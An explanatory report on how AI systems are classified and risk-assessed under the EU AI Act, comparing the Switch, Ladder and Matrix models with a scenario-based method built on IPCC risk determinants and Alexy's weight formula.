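# Classifying AI systems and assessing their risks under the EU AI Act: the Switch, Ladder and Matrix models and the scenario-based method

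## The authors, their papers and the AI Act's risk categories

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The requirements for an AI system depend on the risk it poses, so someone must first decide how risky each system is. Companies that write their own rules for AI face the same problem. For example, a bank that promises to use AI responsibly must decide which of its programs the promise covers. Lawyers call this the material scope of the rules, meaning the systems or uses to which they apply.

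Two lines of work on this decision have ties to the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. One compares ways of sorting AI systems, and the other proposes a way to estimate the risk of a particular system in the setting where people use it.

### The lab and the papers

The philosopher Luciano Floridi directed the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford before he moved to Yale University and its Digital Ethics Center. He co-authored the work on both the Switch, Ladder and Matrix models and the scenario-based method, though the label "Oxford" fits the work on the models better.

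*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to classify AI systems and finds three patterns: a yes-or-no test (the Switch), a set of ordered risk levels (the Ladder) and a classification by several dimensions at once (the Matrix). Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi were at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Margi Sheth was at the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded Mökander. The fourth author was David Watson. The industry link helps explain the choice of problem. In an earlier case study, based on interviews with managers and software developers in the biopharmaceutical industry, Mökander and Floridi had found that companies had trouble even listing their own AI systems. The paper approaches classification from the point of view of a company writing a voluntary policy, though it promotes no product. It sets legal analysis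 aside and uses the EU proposal mainly as an illustration.

The second line of work comes mostly from Italy. Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari and Antonino Rotolo are at the University of Bologna. Their co-author Mariarosaria Taddeo was at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Floridi by then listed Bologna and Yale as his affiliations. Fujitsu funded Novelli.

This group wrote three texts that are easy to confuse. The earliest to appear in a journal is a five-page article in *AI & Society* (2023). It borrows a risk assessment framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and applies it in outline to large language models, with no calculation. A much longer working paper from the same year adds a numerical test based on legal philosopher Robert Alexy's formula for weighing competing legal principles.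 Its revised version, *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal *Digital Society* in March 2024. It also sets out three uses for the method: helping the Commission implement the Act, letting companies contest a high-risk label, and running a company's internal risk management. The group thought the second and third were more feasible at that stage of the legislation.

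### The four risk categories

They object that the Act fixes a system's risk by its broad field of use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk and draws them as a pyramid. The articles of the law are less neatly divided, but they ban certain practices, regulate a class of "high-risk" systems and impose transparency duties on some others. The Commission calls the remaining systems minimal risk.

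| Risk category | Example | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring that leads to unjustified bad treatment | A ban on sale and use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest ban |
| High | Software that sorts job applications | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
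| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine; marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | None specific to the category; voluntary codes of conduct | Not applicable |

The Commission counts nine banned practices, including untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

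An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is under product safety law, which applies when the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product legislation also requires an outside body to assess conformity. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include exam scoring and credit scoring.

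Most of the law's duties for these systems fall on providers, the firms that develop them and put them on the market. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. It must then show that the system conforms. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself, and outside assessors are involved only for biometric systems. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, have fewer duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

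The categories can overlap. A chatbot that decides who gets a public benefit is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. Article 4, on the AI literacy of staff, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those at the lowest risk level. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter outside the four levels.

### What changed after the drafts

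None of the papers discusses the Act in its final form. Mökander and colleagues worked from the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which defined an AI system partly by a list of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. They called the definition "broad by any standard". The adopted Act has no such list and follows the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose main criterion is whether a machine-based system infers from its input how to generate outputs.

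Novelli and colleagues used the Parliament's compromise text of May 2023, and some of what they describe never became law. For example, their list of unacceptable systems includes emotion recognition in policing and border control, but the adopted ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. The transparency duties they cite as Article 52 are now in Article 50, and the voluntary codes moved from Article 69 to Article 95.

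Three provisions matter most for their argument, since each lets somebody look past the broad field of use.

**Article 6(3)** exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Parliament's draft had already contained a test of significance, and the group welcomed it while asking what method anyone would use to apply it. As Novelli and colleagues describe the draft, a company would have had to argue from the severity, intensity, likelihood and duration of the harm and from the people it might hit. The legislators ended up with something more mechanical. A system qualifies only if it meets at least one of four conditions:

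- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

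A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, even if it meets any of the four conditions for exemption. Software that scores job applicants on their likely performance is therefore high-risk, however small its part in the final decision, while software that only converts their CVs into a common format is probably exempt.

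The provider makes this judgement, and it must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in a public EU database. Novelli and colleagues had a different arrangement in mind, in which deployers would dispute the label. A deployer knows the actual setting of use far better than a provider does, so the change removes some of the information their method needs.

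**Article 7** lets the Commission amend the high-risk list without a new law. It can add a use if the risk equals or exceeds that of uses already on the list, and it can remove one that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. The criteria include the system's autonomy, the harm it has already caused, the dependence and vulnerability of the people affected, how easy the outcome is to reverse, and the likely benefits. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a use in any other area would require an amendment by Parliament and Council. Either institution can also block a change to the list within three months or revoke the Commission's power to make changes. Article 7 covers changes to whole classes of use, not assessments of individual systems.

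Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who it may affect, what specific harms could follow, how people will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. They then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. This comes closer than anything else in the Act to assessing a system in its setting. The Parliament's draft put the duty on deployers of high-risk systems generally. The final version covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, and it excludes critical infrastructure. It does not cover a private employer with a recruitment tool. The assessment also doesn't change a system's classification, so the system remains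 high-risk even if the deployer finds little risk.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems, including these three articles, do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, so the delay left companies unsure what would be enough.

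The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted them as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* delays the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm COBALT (2026) notes, six days before the original deadline for Annex III uses.

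The delay can be longer in practice, because a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This also applies to later units of the same type and model, provided at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date. A provider that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could go on selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

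Some of the amendments bear on classification itself:

- **Safety components.** AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- **Machinery.** Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write matching requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
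- **Exempt systems.** Providers that use Article 6(3) must still register, but they no longer have to include a summary of their grounds in the database entry. Authorities can ask for the full assessment; the public loses the short version.
- **Impact assessments.** Deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments under Article 27, and the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, must supply a questionnaire.
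- **A new ban.** Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if that is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that the EU mainly gave itself more time. This seems right for the Annex III list, because the eight areas, the four conditions of Article 6(3) and the Commission's powers under Article 7 have not changed since 2024. The objection to fixed categories therefore still applies. "Cosmetic" is too strong for AI in machinery, since that whole product sector has moved to another law.

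As of early December 2026, the bans, the literacy duty, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties apply. The transparency duties include marking synthetic content. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with that requirement.

Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, and the legislators did not postpone this duty. The Commission missed the deadline. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), a report by an association of privacy professionals, describes the delay as a key reason why the Omnibus passed so quickly. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the compliance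 firm Secure Privacy (2026), which expected a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the draft still appears to be the only version available. The final guidelines will not be binding, but the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects them to influence how national authorities interpret Article 6 from 2027 onwards.

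## Choosing between the Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

An organisation cannot apply AI rules until it knows which of its systems they cover. If this is unclear, whichever projects happen to attract attention will get extra scrutiny, and employees will have little reason to see the rules as fair. The organisation may also repeat work it already does. Mökander and colleagues point out that many of the problems associated with AI have other causes. Human decision-makers also discriminate and make inconsistent decisions, and trade secrets often conceal more than complex algorithms do. Most large organisations already have procedures for data protection and for overseeing human decisions, and AI rules without a clear scope will duplicate some of these and conflict with others.

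Their review proposes no new model. The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix are deliberately simplified patterns, and many organisations mix them. The authors also assume that the organisation has already chosen its ethical principles and means to follow them. They judge each model by three criteria:

- It should be fit for purpose, which means neither overinclusive (covering systems that need no extra oversight) nor underinclusive (missing systems that do).
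- It should be simple and clear. Staff without technical training should be able to place a use case with little effort, ideally by checking conditions that a system either meets or does not.
- It should be stable over time, so it should not depend on technical details that will soon be out of date.

### The Switch

A Switch is a yes-or-no test. The paper's example is a definition from the engineering association IEEE, in its 2020 standard 7010 on how autonomous systems affect human well-being. It defines an AI system as a computer-controlled system that carries out a task with limited or no human intervention, makes decisions "by independent inference" and is capable of "successfully adapting to its context". A system counts as AI if and only if it meets every condition, so an expert system that organises information for a human decision-maker but never adapts does not count.

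Not every definition can work this way. Mökander and colleagues contrast the IEEE's definition with one from AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch's definition counts the whole political and economic environment around a system as part of the system. A project manager cannot use it to decide whether a form needs to be filled in, though it may be a good way to study a welfare algorithm.

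The Switch is easy to remember and explain, but autonomy and adaptation come in degrees, so any cut-off will catch some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. A cut-off that covers more systems is safer but costs more. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* cites an estimate by the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the Commission's 2021 proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, but doubts that anyone can be so precise. A Switch that mentions neural networks will become outdated sooner than one that describes what a system can do.

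A Switch also doesn't show how much oversight a system needs. If every system that passes the test is treated the same way, a spam filter requires the same paperwork as a program that prioritises emergency patients. The authors therefore think a Switch is feasible only as part of a flexible framework, in which staff do an initial review of every system and escalate the few that need more.

### The Ladder

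A Ladder puts that sorting into the classification itself. The German Data Ethics Commission, an expert body, proposed five levels according to a system's potential for harm:

1. With no or negligible potential for harm, no special measures apply.
2. With some potential, there are measures such as transparency duties or monitoring.
3. With regular or significant potential, the system may also need approval before use.
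4. With serious potential, supervisory bodies may also get a live interface for constant oversight.
5. If the potential for harm is untenable, the system faces a complete or partial ban.

A system's level on the Ladder depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Two systems with the same technology can therefore be on different levels, for example if one recommends films and the other recommends job applicants. Basing levels on risk also keeps the Ladder stable, since a new technique does not require a new scale. The Ladder suits large organisations, most of which have risk management procedures they can extend.

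The harm is difficult to estimate, and someone usually has to do it before the system is in use. Exact probabilities are seldom available, and indirect effects over several years are even harder to quantify. The people making the estimate may also want a particular answer. Mökander and colleagues note that executives under pressure to cut costs may not welcome many warnings, and that developers may prefer to deal with a risk quietly when escalating it could end their project. This problem seems more serious than the paper's short treatment suggests, because a company that classifies its own systems faces few outside checks on a low rating.

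One partial remedy is to replace general judgements with things people can observe. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed a label for AI systems modelled on the energy label for appliances. It breaks values such as transparency into measurable criteria. The Ladder itself does not prescribe a way to measure harm, and Novelli and colleagues try to supply one with their scenario-based method.

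### The Matrix

A Matrix describes a system along several dimensions at once. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses four in its framework for classifying AI systems:

- context, which includes the sector, the scale of use, the users and whether the activity is critical;
- data and input, including how someone collected the data and how good they are;
- the AI model, including its type and how it acquires its capabilities;
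- task and output, meaning what the system does and what actions follow.

Some entries are binary, such as whether the user is an expert. Others are categories, such as structured or unstructured data, and a few need a written answer.

All this detail helps developers find remedies, whereas a single risk level would show only that a problem is serious. If a system treats one group of people unfairly, knowing how the developer collected the data helps to correct the data before training, knowing the model type helps to adjust the training itself, and knowing the output helps to correct results afterwards.

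The Matrix can also help users correct a hasty judgement about a whole sector. Healthcare is usually a critical sector, but Mökander and colleagues observe that a hospital's administrative time-tracking system need not be critical.

The main burden of using a Matrix is the staff time it takes. Four dimensions with three levels each already give 81 combinations, and the OECD's framework has far more than four entries. The dimensions also affect one another, and some of the technical categories will go out of date. A full description of a system also contains no cut-off, which is a problem for anyone who wants to settle the scope of a policy. The authors concede that a Matrix may inform policy without helping an organisation define what its rules cover.

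Formally, a Switch is a Ladder with two levels, and a Ladder is a Matrix with one dimension. Mökander and colleagues describe the choice between them as a three-way trade-off between fitness for purpose, simplicity and stability, which organisations have to settle case by case. By their account, the Ladder loses some simplicity but does well on the other two criteria, while the Matrix does worse than the Ladder on both simplicity and stability. The reason to choose a Matrix is therefore the detail it gives about remedies, and it probably makes most sense as a second step, for systems that a Switch or a Ladder has already picked out.

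### Three systems, three models

The paper does not apply all three models to the same systems. The comparison below does so as an illustration, with placements made for this report. It uses three hypothetical systems: a hospital time tracker that adds up working hours by fixed rules, a CV-screening tool that ranks applicants and keeps learning from new hiring decisions, and an expert system that suggests diagnoses from rules written by doctors and never learns.

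| System | Switch (IEEE) | Ladder (German levels) | Matrix (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time tracker | Out: it neither infers nor adapts | Level 1, or 2 if errors could affect pay | Critical sector but routine task; fixed rules. Ordinary payroll and data protection checks are enough |
| CV-screening tool | In | Level 3 | Affects livelihoods; learns from past hiring. Check the data for bias and compare results between groups |
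| Diagnostic expert system | Out: it does not adapt | Level 3 or 4 | Critical sector and task; trained users; rules from experts. Have clinicians review the rules regularly |

The models' results differ most for the expert system. A wrong suggestion could injure a patient, yet the IEEE's definition excludes the system because it doesn't learn. The Ladder includes it, but two sensible assessors could assign it different levels, and the difference in cost between approval before use and constant oversight is large.

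Under a Switch, a system's classification can depend on a detail that matters little to the people affected. If the vendor of the CV tool stops it from learning after release, the tool arguably no longer adapts to its context and falls outside the definition, yet applicants would face much the same risk as before. If "adapting" were read more loosely, so that responding to each new CV was enough, the condition would exclude very little.

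All three models lead to roughly the same treatment of the time tracker. A crude Ladder that assigns levels by sector would be a mistake here, because it would put every program in a hospital near the top.

### The AI Act's Switch and Ladder

The AI Act combines two of the models. Its definition of an AI system works as a Switch, and its risk categories then form a Ladder. Mökander and colleagues described the 2021 proposal this way, and the adopted law has the same structure.

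The Switch has changed since the 2021 proposal, which required only that software use a listed technique and produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The list included statistical approaches, so much ordinary data analysis could qualify.

The adopted definition has seven elements, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain one by one. An AI system

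1. is machine-based;
2. is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

Most of these criteria exclude very few systems. Any computer is a machine, and a system counts as autonomous if it can produce an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. The word "may" makes adaptation optional. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether it infers.

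Part of the old list of techniques also remains in a recital, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that allow inference. It omits statistical approaches and excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The adopted definition is therefore only somewhat narrower than the one criticised in the paper.

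In its guidelines, adopted in July 2025, the Commission tries to mark the boundary with examples. It excludes database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and programs that predict tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis because they draw conclusions about new patients from encoded knowledge.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and judges positions with a fixed formula. It counts expert systems as AI but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. It excludes some simple prediction systems because of their modest performance, even though they technically use machine learning. It also treats many years of established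 use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. If that sign carried much weight, a system could stop counting as AI simply because it had been used for long enough, and the test should be more stable than that.

The three systems from the table are classified differently again under the Act. A time tracker that adds up hours by fixed rules does basic data processing and is not an AI system. If the hospital replaces it with AI software, the classification depends on what the software does with the hours. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples on its help site for the Act, describes an AI system that compiles attendance records into monthly reports for managers. That system is exempt from the high-risk rules because it doesn't score or flag anyone. However, the high-risk list includes monitoring workers' behaviour, and the Commission's draft guidelines on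 high-risk systems count punctuality as behaviour. A version that reports late nurses to their managers would therefore probably be high-risk.

The CV tool is high-risk whether or not it keeps learning, and even if a recruiter checks every ranking. In the European Commission's draft, whether a system falls under a listed use depends on its intended purpose, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, such as preparatory work. The diagnostic expert system counts as AI under the Commission's main interpretation, and it is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

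The European Commission says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. That overlooks the general duty on AI literacy, but it explains why the EU can use a broad Switch without imposing much burden, because most systems it covers go straight to the bottom of the Ladder. Wrongly excluding a system is more serious. A program that decides benefit claims using rules written by officials may fall outside the definition, and then neither the high-risk duties nor the bans apply to it, however much harm it does.

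Mökander and colleagues raise a similar doubt at the end of their paper. They suspect that a definition of AI for all sectors and technologies may be neither feasible nor desirable, because ethical problems often come from the decision rather than the tool. For the same reason, they think blanket bans on specific technologies are often unhelpful. They would rather regulate the decision-making process, and they point to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress that would have made companies describe the process they wanted to automate and justify how the AI system would improve it.

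The AI Act mostly prohibits particular uses, such as emotion recognition at work, and leaves the underlying technology legal for other uses, so the argument about bans is weaker against the Act than it may seem. The argument about definitions is stronger, as the benefits program shows.

The authors concede that the law needs more precision than a company policy. A company can tolerate some ambiguity about what its policy covers, but a court has to decide whether a law applies to a particular system. The European Commission's guidelines offer limited help. They are not binding, and in them the Commission warns against applying the definition "mechanically" and says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means, so the maker of a borderline expert system may have to wait for a court case to learn whether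 the definition covers it.

### How consistently people classify systems

Mökander and colleagues argue that a Switch is simple and a Matrix is not, but they don't test this on users. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a relevant experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In late 2020, CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants read short descriptions of systems such as a missile defence system, a credit-scoring tool and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and classified them with one of four frameworks, producing 1,831 classifications.

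Frameworks A, B and C had two dimensions, the system's autonomy and its impact, and differed mainly in their wording. Framework D had nine dimensions and was a version of the OECD framework, so the experiment tested the paper's example of a Matrix. Aiken called a result consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level experts had chosen.

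Respondents did not do very well with any framework. With Framework C, they were consistent on 44% of the items and accurate on 44%. With Framework D, they were consistent on 51% and accurate on 48%. On autonomy and impact, the two dimensions the frameworks shared, consistency was nearly equal (44% for C and 43% for D). Having nine dimensions instead of two did not make respondents less consistent, which counts against the view that a Matrix is hard to apply simply because of its length. But the respondents worked from ready-made descriptions, whereas in a company much of the work would be finding the information.

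Presentation made a large difference. Half of the people who used Framework A received a rubric (a table summarizing the levels), and they did better than the other half. Frameworks C and D, which both included a rubric, more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate results compared with Framework A without the rubric. Framework C also replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", labels that describe what the system does without a person. If a company's staff classify systems inconsistently, improving the form they use may be cheaper than adopting a different model.

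Respondents were much better at judging impact than autonomy. Using Framework C, they classified impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for only two. Using Framework D, they did not classify autonomy both consistently and accurately for any system. For a program that predicts interactions between drugs, 76% agreed on medium autonomy, but the experts had rated it low. Respondents also did poorly on technical questions. They reached the threshold for one system out of seven when asked how a model acquires its capabilities, and for two when asked about the structure of its data.

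These results count against the Switch more than the Ladder, because autonomy is a central condition in the IEEE's definition and an element of the AI Act's, while a Ladder depends mainly on impact. Even a one-sentence definition that is easy to remember can be hard to apply. Respondents in the first round also did poorly on three systems that Aiken had included as examples of non-AI. The evidence is indirect, since respondents were choosing between levels of autonomy, not answering a yes-or-no question.

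Respondents also sometimes misjudged impact. In the experiment, 64% thought that a tool for rating the quality of face photographs posed a fundamental risk to human rights, although its description mentioned only developers using the scores to check an image's reliability. Aiken suspects that public debate about facial recognition influenced them.

Most respondents were not specialists, and the experts whose answers served as the standard sometimes disagreed. Aiken also gave the task to eleven US government officials, who matched the experts on 58% of items, compared with 52% for the online respondents. Eleven people are too few to show whether trained staff would do much better.

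## Assessing a system's risk in its actual setting

A Ladder depends on someone's estimate of the harm a system could do. Under the AI Act, the legislators made most of these estimates themselves, once for each field of use. Novelli and colleagues consider this the main flaw in the Act's approach to risk.

Their objection is partly factual. The Act takes account of the technology and the rights it might affect, but much less of how a particular source of harm would affect particular people, or of what already protects them. For example, data protection law already requires an impact assessment before risky processing of personal data, so the remaining risk may be lower than the risk the system would pose without that safeguard.

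They also argue on legal grounds that fundamental rights are principles, which a measure can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree and which often conflict. A policing tool may improve public safety but weaken equality, and the size of each effect depends on the tool and the place. They read the Act as treating rights like technical standards, which a product either meets or fails. By fixing one category for a whole field, the legislators settled the balance between safety and equality in advance for every system in it, so the rules will be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

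Mantelero's book chapter on the 2023 drafts, *The AI Act* (2025), gives an example of a rule that is too strict. The high-risk entry on assessing students could cover software that automates part of an exam at little risk to anyone. Article 6(3) now exempts some software of this kind. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the exemption depends on the type of task, not on an estimate of harm.

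### Step 1: describe the scenario

Novelli and colleagues would keep the four risk categories but attach them to scenarios instead of fields. The same system could then be a minimal risk in one setting and an unacceptable one in another.

The scenario-based method uses a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has often described climate risk as the result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues (2021) added response as a fourth determinant, divided each determinant into individual drivers, and included interactions with other types of risk. The analogy is reasonable, since climate risk and AI risk both depend heavily on who is exposed and where. But a court that buys new software has no records comparable to the long records of floods and heatwaves that climate researchers use.

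The authors' main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Determinant | Meaning | Drivers in the reoffending example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sources of possible harm | An opaque or unreliable model; outdated or incomplete training data; a score that does not measure what it should |
| Exposure | The people and values within reach of the hazard | Defendants; equality, transparency, the right to a defence, and criminal culpability (the link between punishment and personal guilt) |
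| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them more likely to suffer harm | Ethnicity, poverty, little education; judges and lawyers who misread the predictions |
| Response | Existing measures that reduce the risk | Data-quality rules, checks for bias, human oversight, a rule against using postcodes |

Drivers can interact in three ways. In an aggregate interaction, they arise independently and jointly raise the risk, as biased data and a separate coding mistake would. In a compounding interaction, they produce a specific effect together. For example, poor data may lead an opaque model to repeatedly overestimate reoffending in one ethnic group, whereas people could spot and correct the problem in a transparent model. In a cascading interaction, one driver sets off others, as when opacity makes a system unpredictable and then hard to manage.

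Determinants also interact with each other. A biased prediction does more damage where defendants already face discrimination, and even more if the judge doesn't understand the score well enough to question it.

The assessor then considers risks from outside the system. If the software leads to an unjustly long detention, its developer or user may face lawsuits, and the prospect of lawsuits may deter investment. Regulation also creates risks, called ancillary risks. A ban gives up the system's benefits, may discourage innovation and leaves the task to whatever replaces the system. In a courtroom, that would often be a judge's unaided prediction, which can also be biased.

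It is unclear where the costs of regulation belong in the calculation. In their 2023 working paper, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues wanted to balance a system's risk against these costs, which makes sense. In the 2024 version, they ask assessors to consider the costs as part of the overall risk magnitude. Taken literally, this would give a system a higher risk rating because it is expensive to regulate, although the expense is a reason for lighter rules.

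The authors also don't explain how to turn a list of drivers into a number. They write that a hazard becomes "heavier" as its drivers grow and combine, but they provide no scale. Two assessors could agree on every driver and still disagree about the result. This is a concern given how inconsistently people classified ready-made descriptions in the CSET experiment.

### Step 2: read off the category

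The provisional category depends on two estimates. The likelihood of harm follows from the hazards and the response measures. The severity follows from the hazards, the exposed values and the vulnerability of the people affected. The authors combine the two in a table, which they adapted from safety research:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
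| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Suppose the reoffending software could cause serious harm. If the likelihood of that harm is 0.7, the risk is unacceptable; at 0.5 it is high, and at 0.15 it is minimal. Better data and real human review could therefore lower the software's risk category by making harm less likely, whereas no safeguard can change a category that depends only on the field of use.

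The table rates major but unlikely harm leniently. Major harm at a likelihood of 0.15 counts only as limited risk, which under the Act would bring little more than transparency duties, while light harm at 0.7 counts as high risk and brings the full set of requirements. If major harm is sixteen times as bad as light harm, a ratio the authors use for importance in their next step, the expected harm is 2.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The authors present the table as an illustration and accept that others might fill in some cells differently, but their example is the less extreme case of moderate harm at a likelihood between 0.20 and 0.40.

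A small difference in an estimate can also change the risk level sharply. For serious harm, the level jumps from minimal to high at 0.20, with no limited level in between.

The likelihood also has no unit. It could refer to one decision, one year or the whole life of the system, so anyone who uses the table has to choose one first. If the software has a 1% chance of seriously wronging any one defendant, it is a minimal risk per defendant. Over 100 defendants, the chance of at least one such wrong is about 63% if the errors are independent, which makes the same software an unacceptable risk.

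### Step 3: test the category for proportionality

The table shows how much harm a system might do, but not whether the rules for that category cost too much. For this the authors turn to Robert Alexy's proportionality test, which has three parts:

- **Suitability:** the measure must promote at least one of the values at stake.
- **Necessity:** no equally suitable measure may do less damage to the competing value.
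- **Proportionality in the narrow sense:** the more a measure harms one value, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

The weight formula puts numbers on the last part. In the simplified version that Novelli and colleagues use, the weight of the restricted value is

(Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

- **Ix** is how strongly the risk category interferes with the value the system serves, such as public safety. A ban scores 16, the high-risk category 4, limited risk 2 and minimal risk 1.
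- **Wx** is the abstract weight of that value, meaning its importance apart from the case.
- **Cy** is how important it is, in this scenario, to protect the competing value, such as criminal culpability. Major importance scores 16, severe 4, moderate 2 and light 1. The findings from the scenario enter the formula here.
- **Wy** is the abstract weight of the competing value, on the same scale.

The authors accept quotients from 1 to 4 and would change the category if the result fell outside this range. They assume that the reoffending software falls under a ban and that the other three values are all 4, so the result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4. This is the upper limit of the range, so they conclude that the ban is appropriate. If Cy drops to 2, the quotient rises to 8, which is outside the range. The authors don't give this second figure and say only that the result "might not fall within the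 range".

The 2024 journal version repeats the working paper's table and figures, including some errors. The authors call a value of 2 "light", though light is 1 on their scale. They also describe the 16 as the interference of the "high-risk" category with "legal certainty", when the example needs the unacceptable category and safety. In two general examples they set Cy at 8, which is not on the scale. One of these gives (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4. Replacing the 8 with 4 or 16, the nearest permitted values, would change the result to 8 or 2 respectively, so whether the category passes depends on which value is used.

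The law behind the example has also changed. The May 2023 draft banned predictions of reoffending based on personality traits and characteristics such as location or past crimes. The adopted Act bans predictions of crime only if they rest solely on profiling or on personality traits. Other software that predicts reoffending for law enforcement is high-risk.

### What the quotient means

In Alexy's theory, a quotient above 1 means that the restricted value prevails. Novelli and colleagues likewise say it means that the value the system serves outweighs the value it puts at risk. A result of 4 in the reoffending example should then mean that safety outweighs culpability and that the ban is unjustified, but they conclude the opposite.

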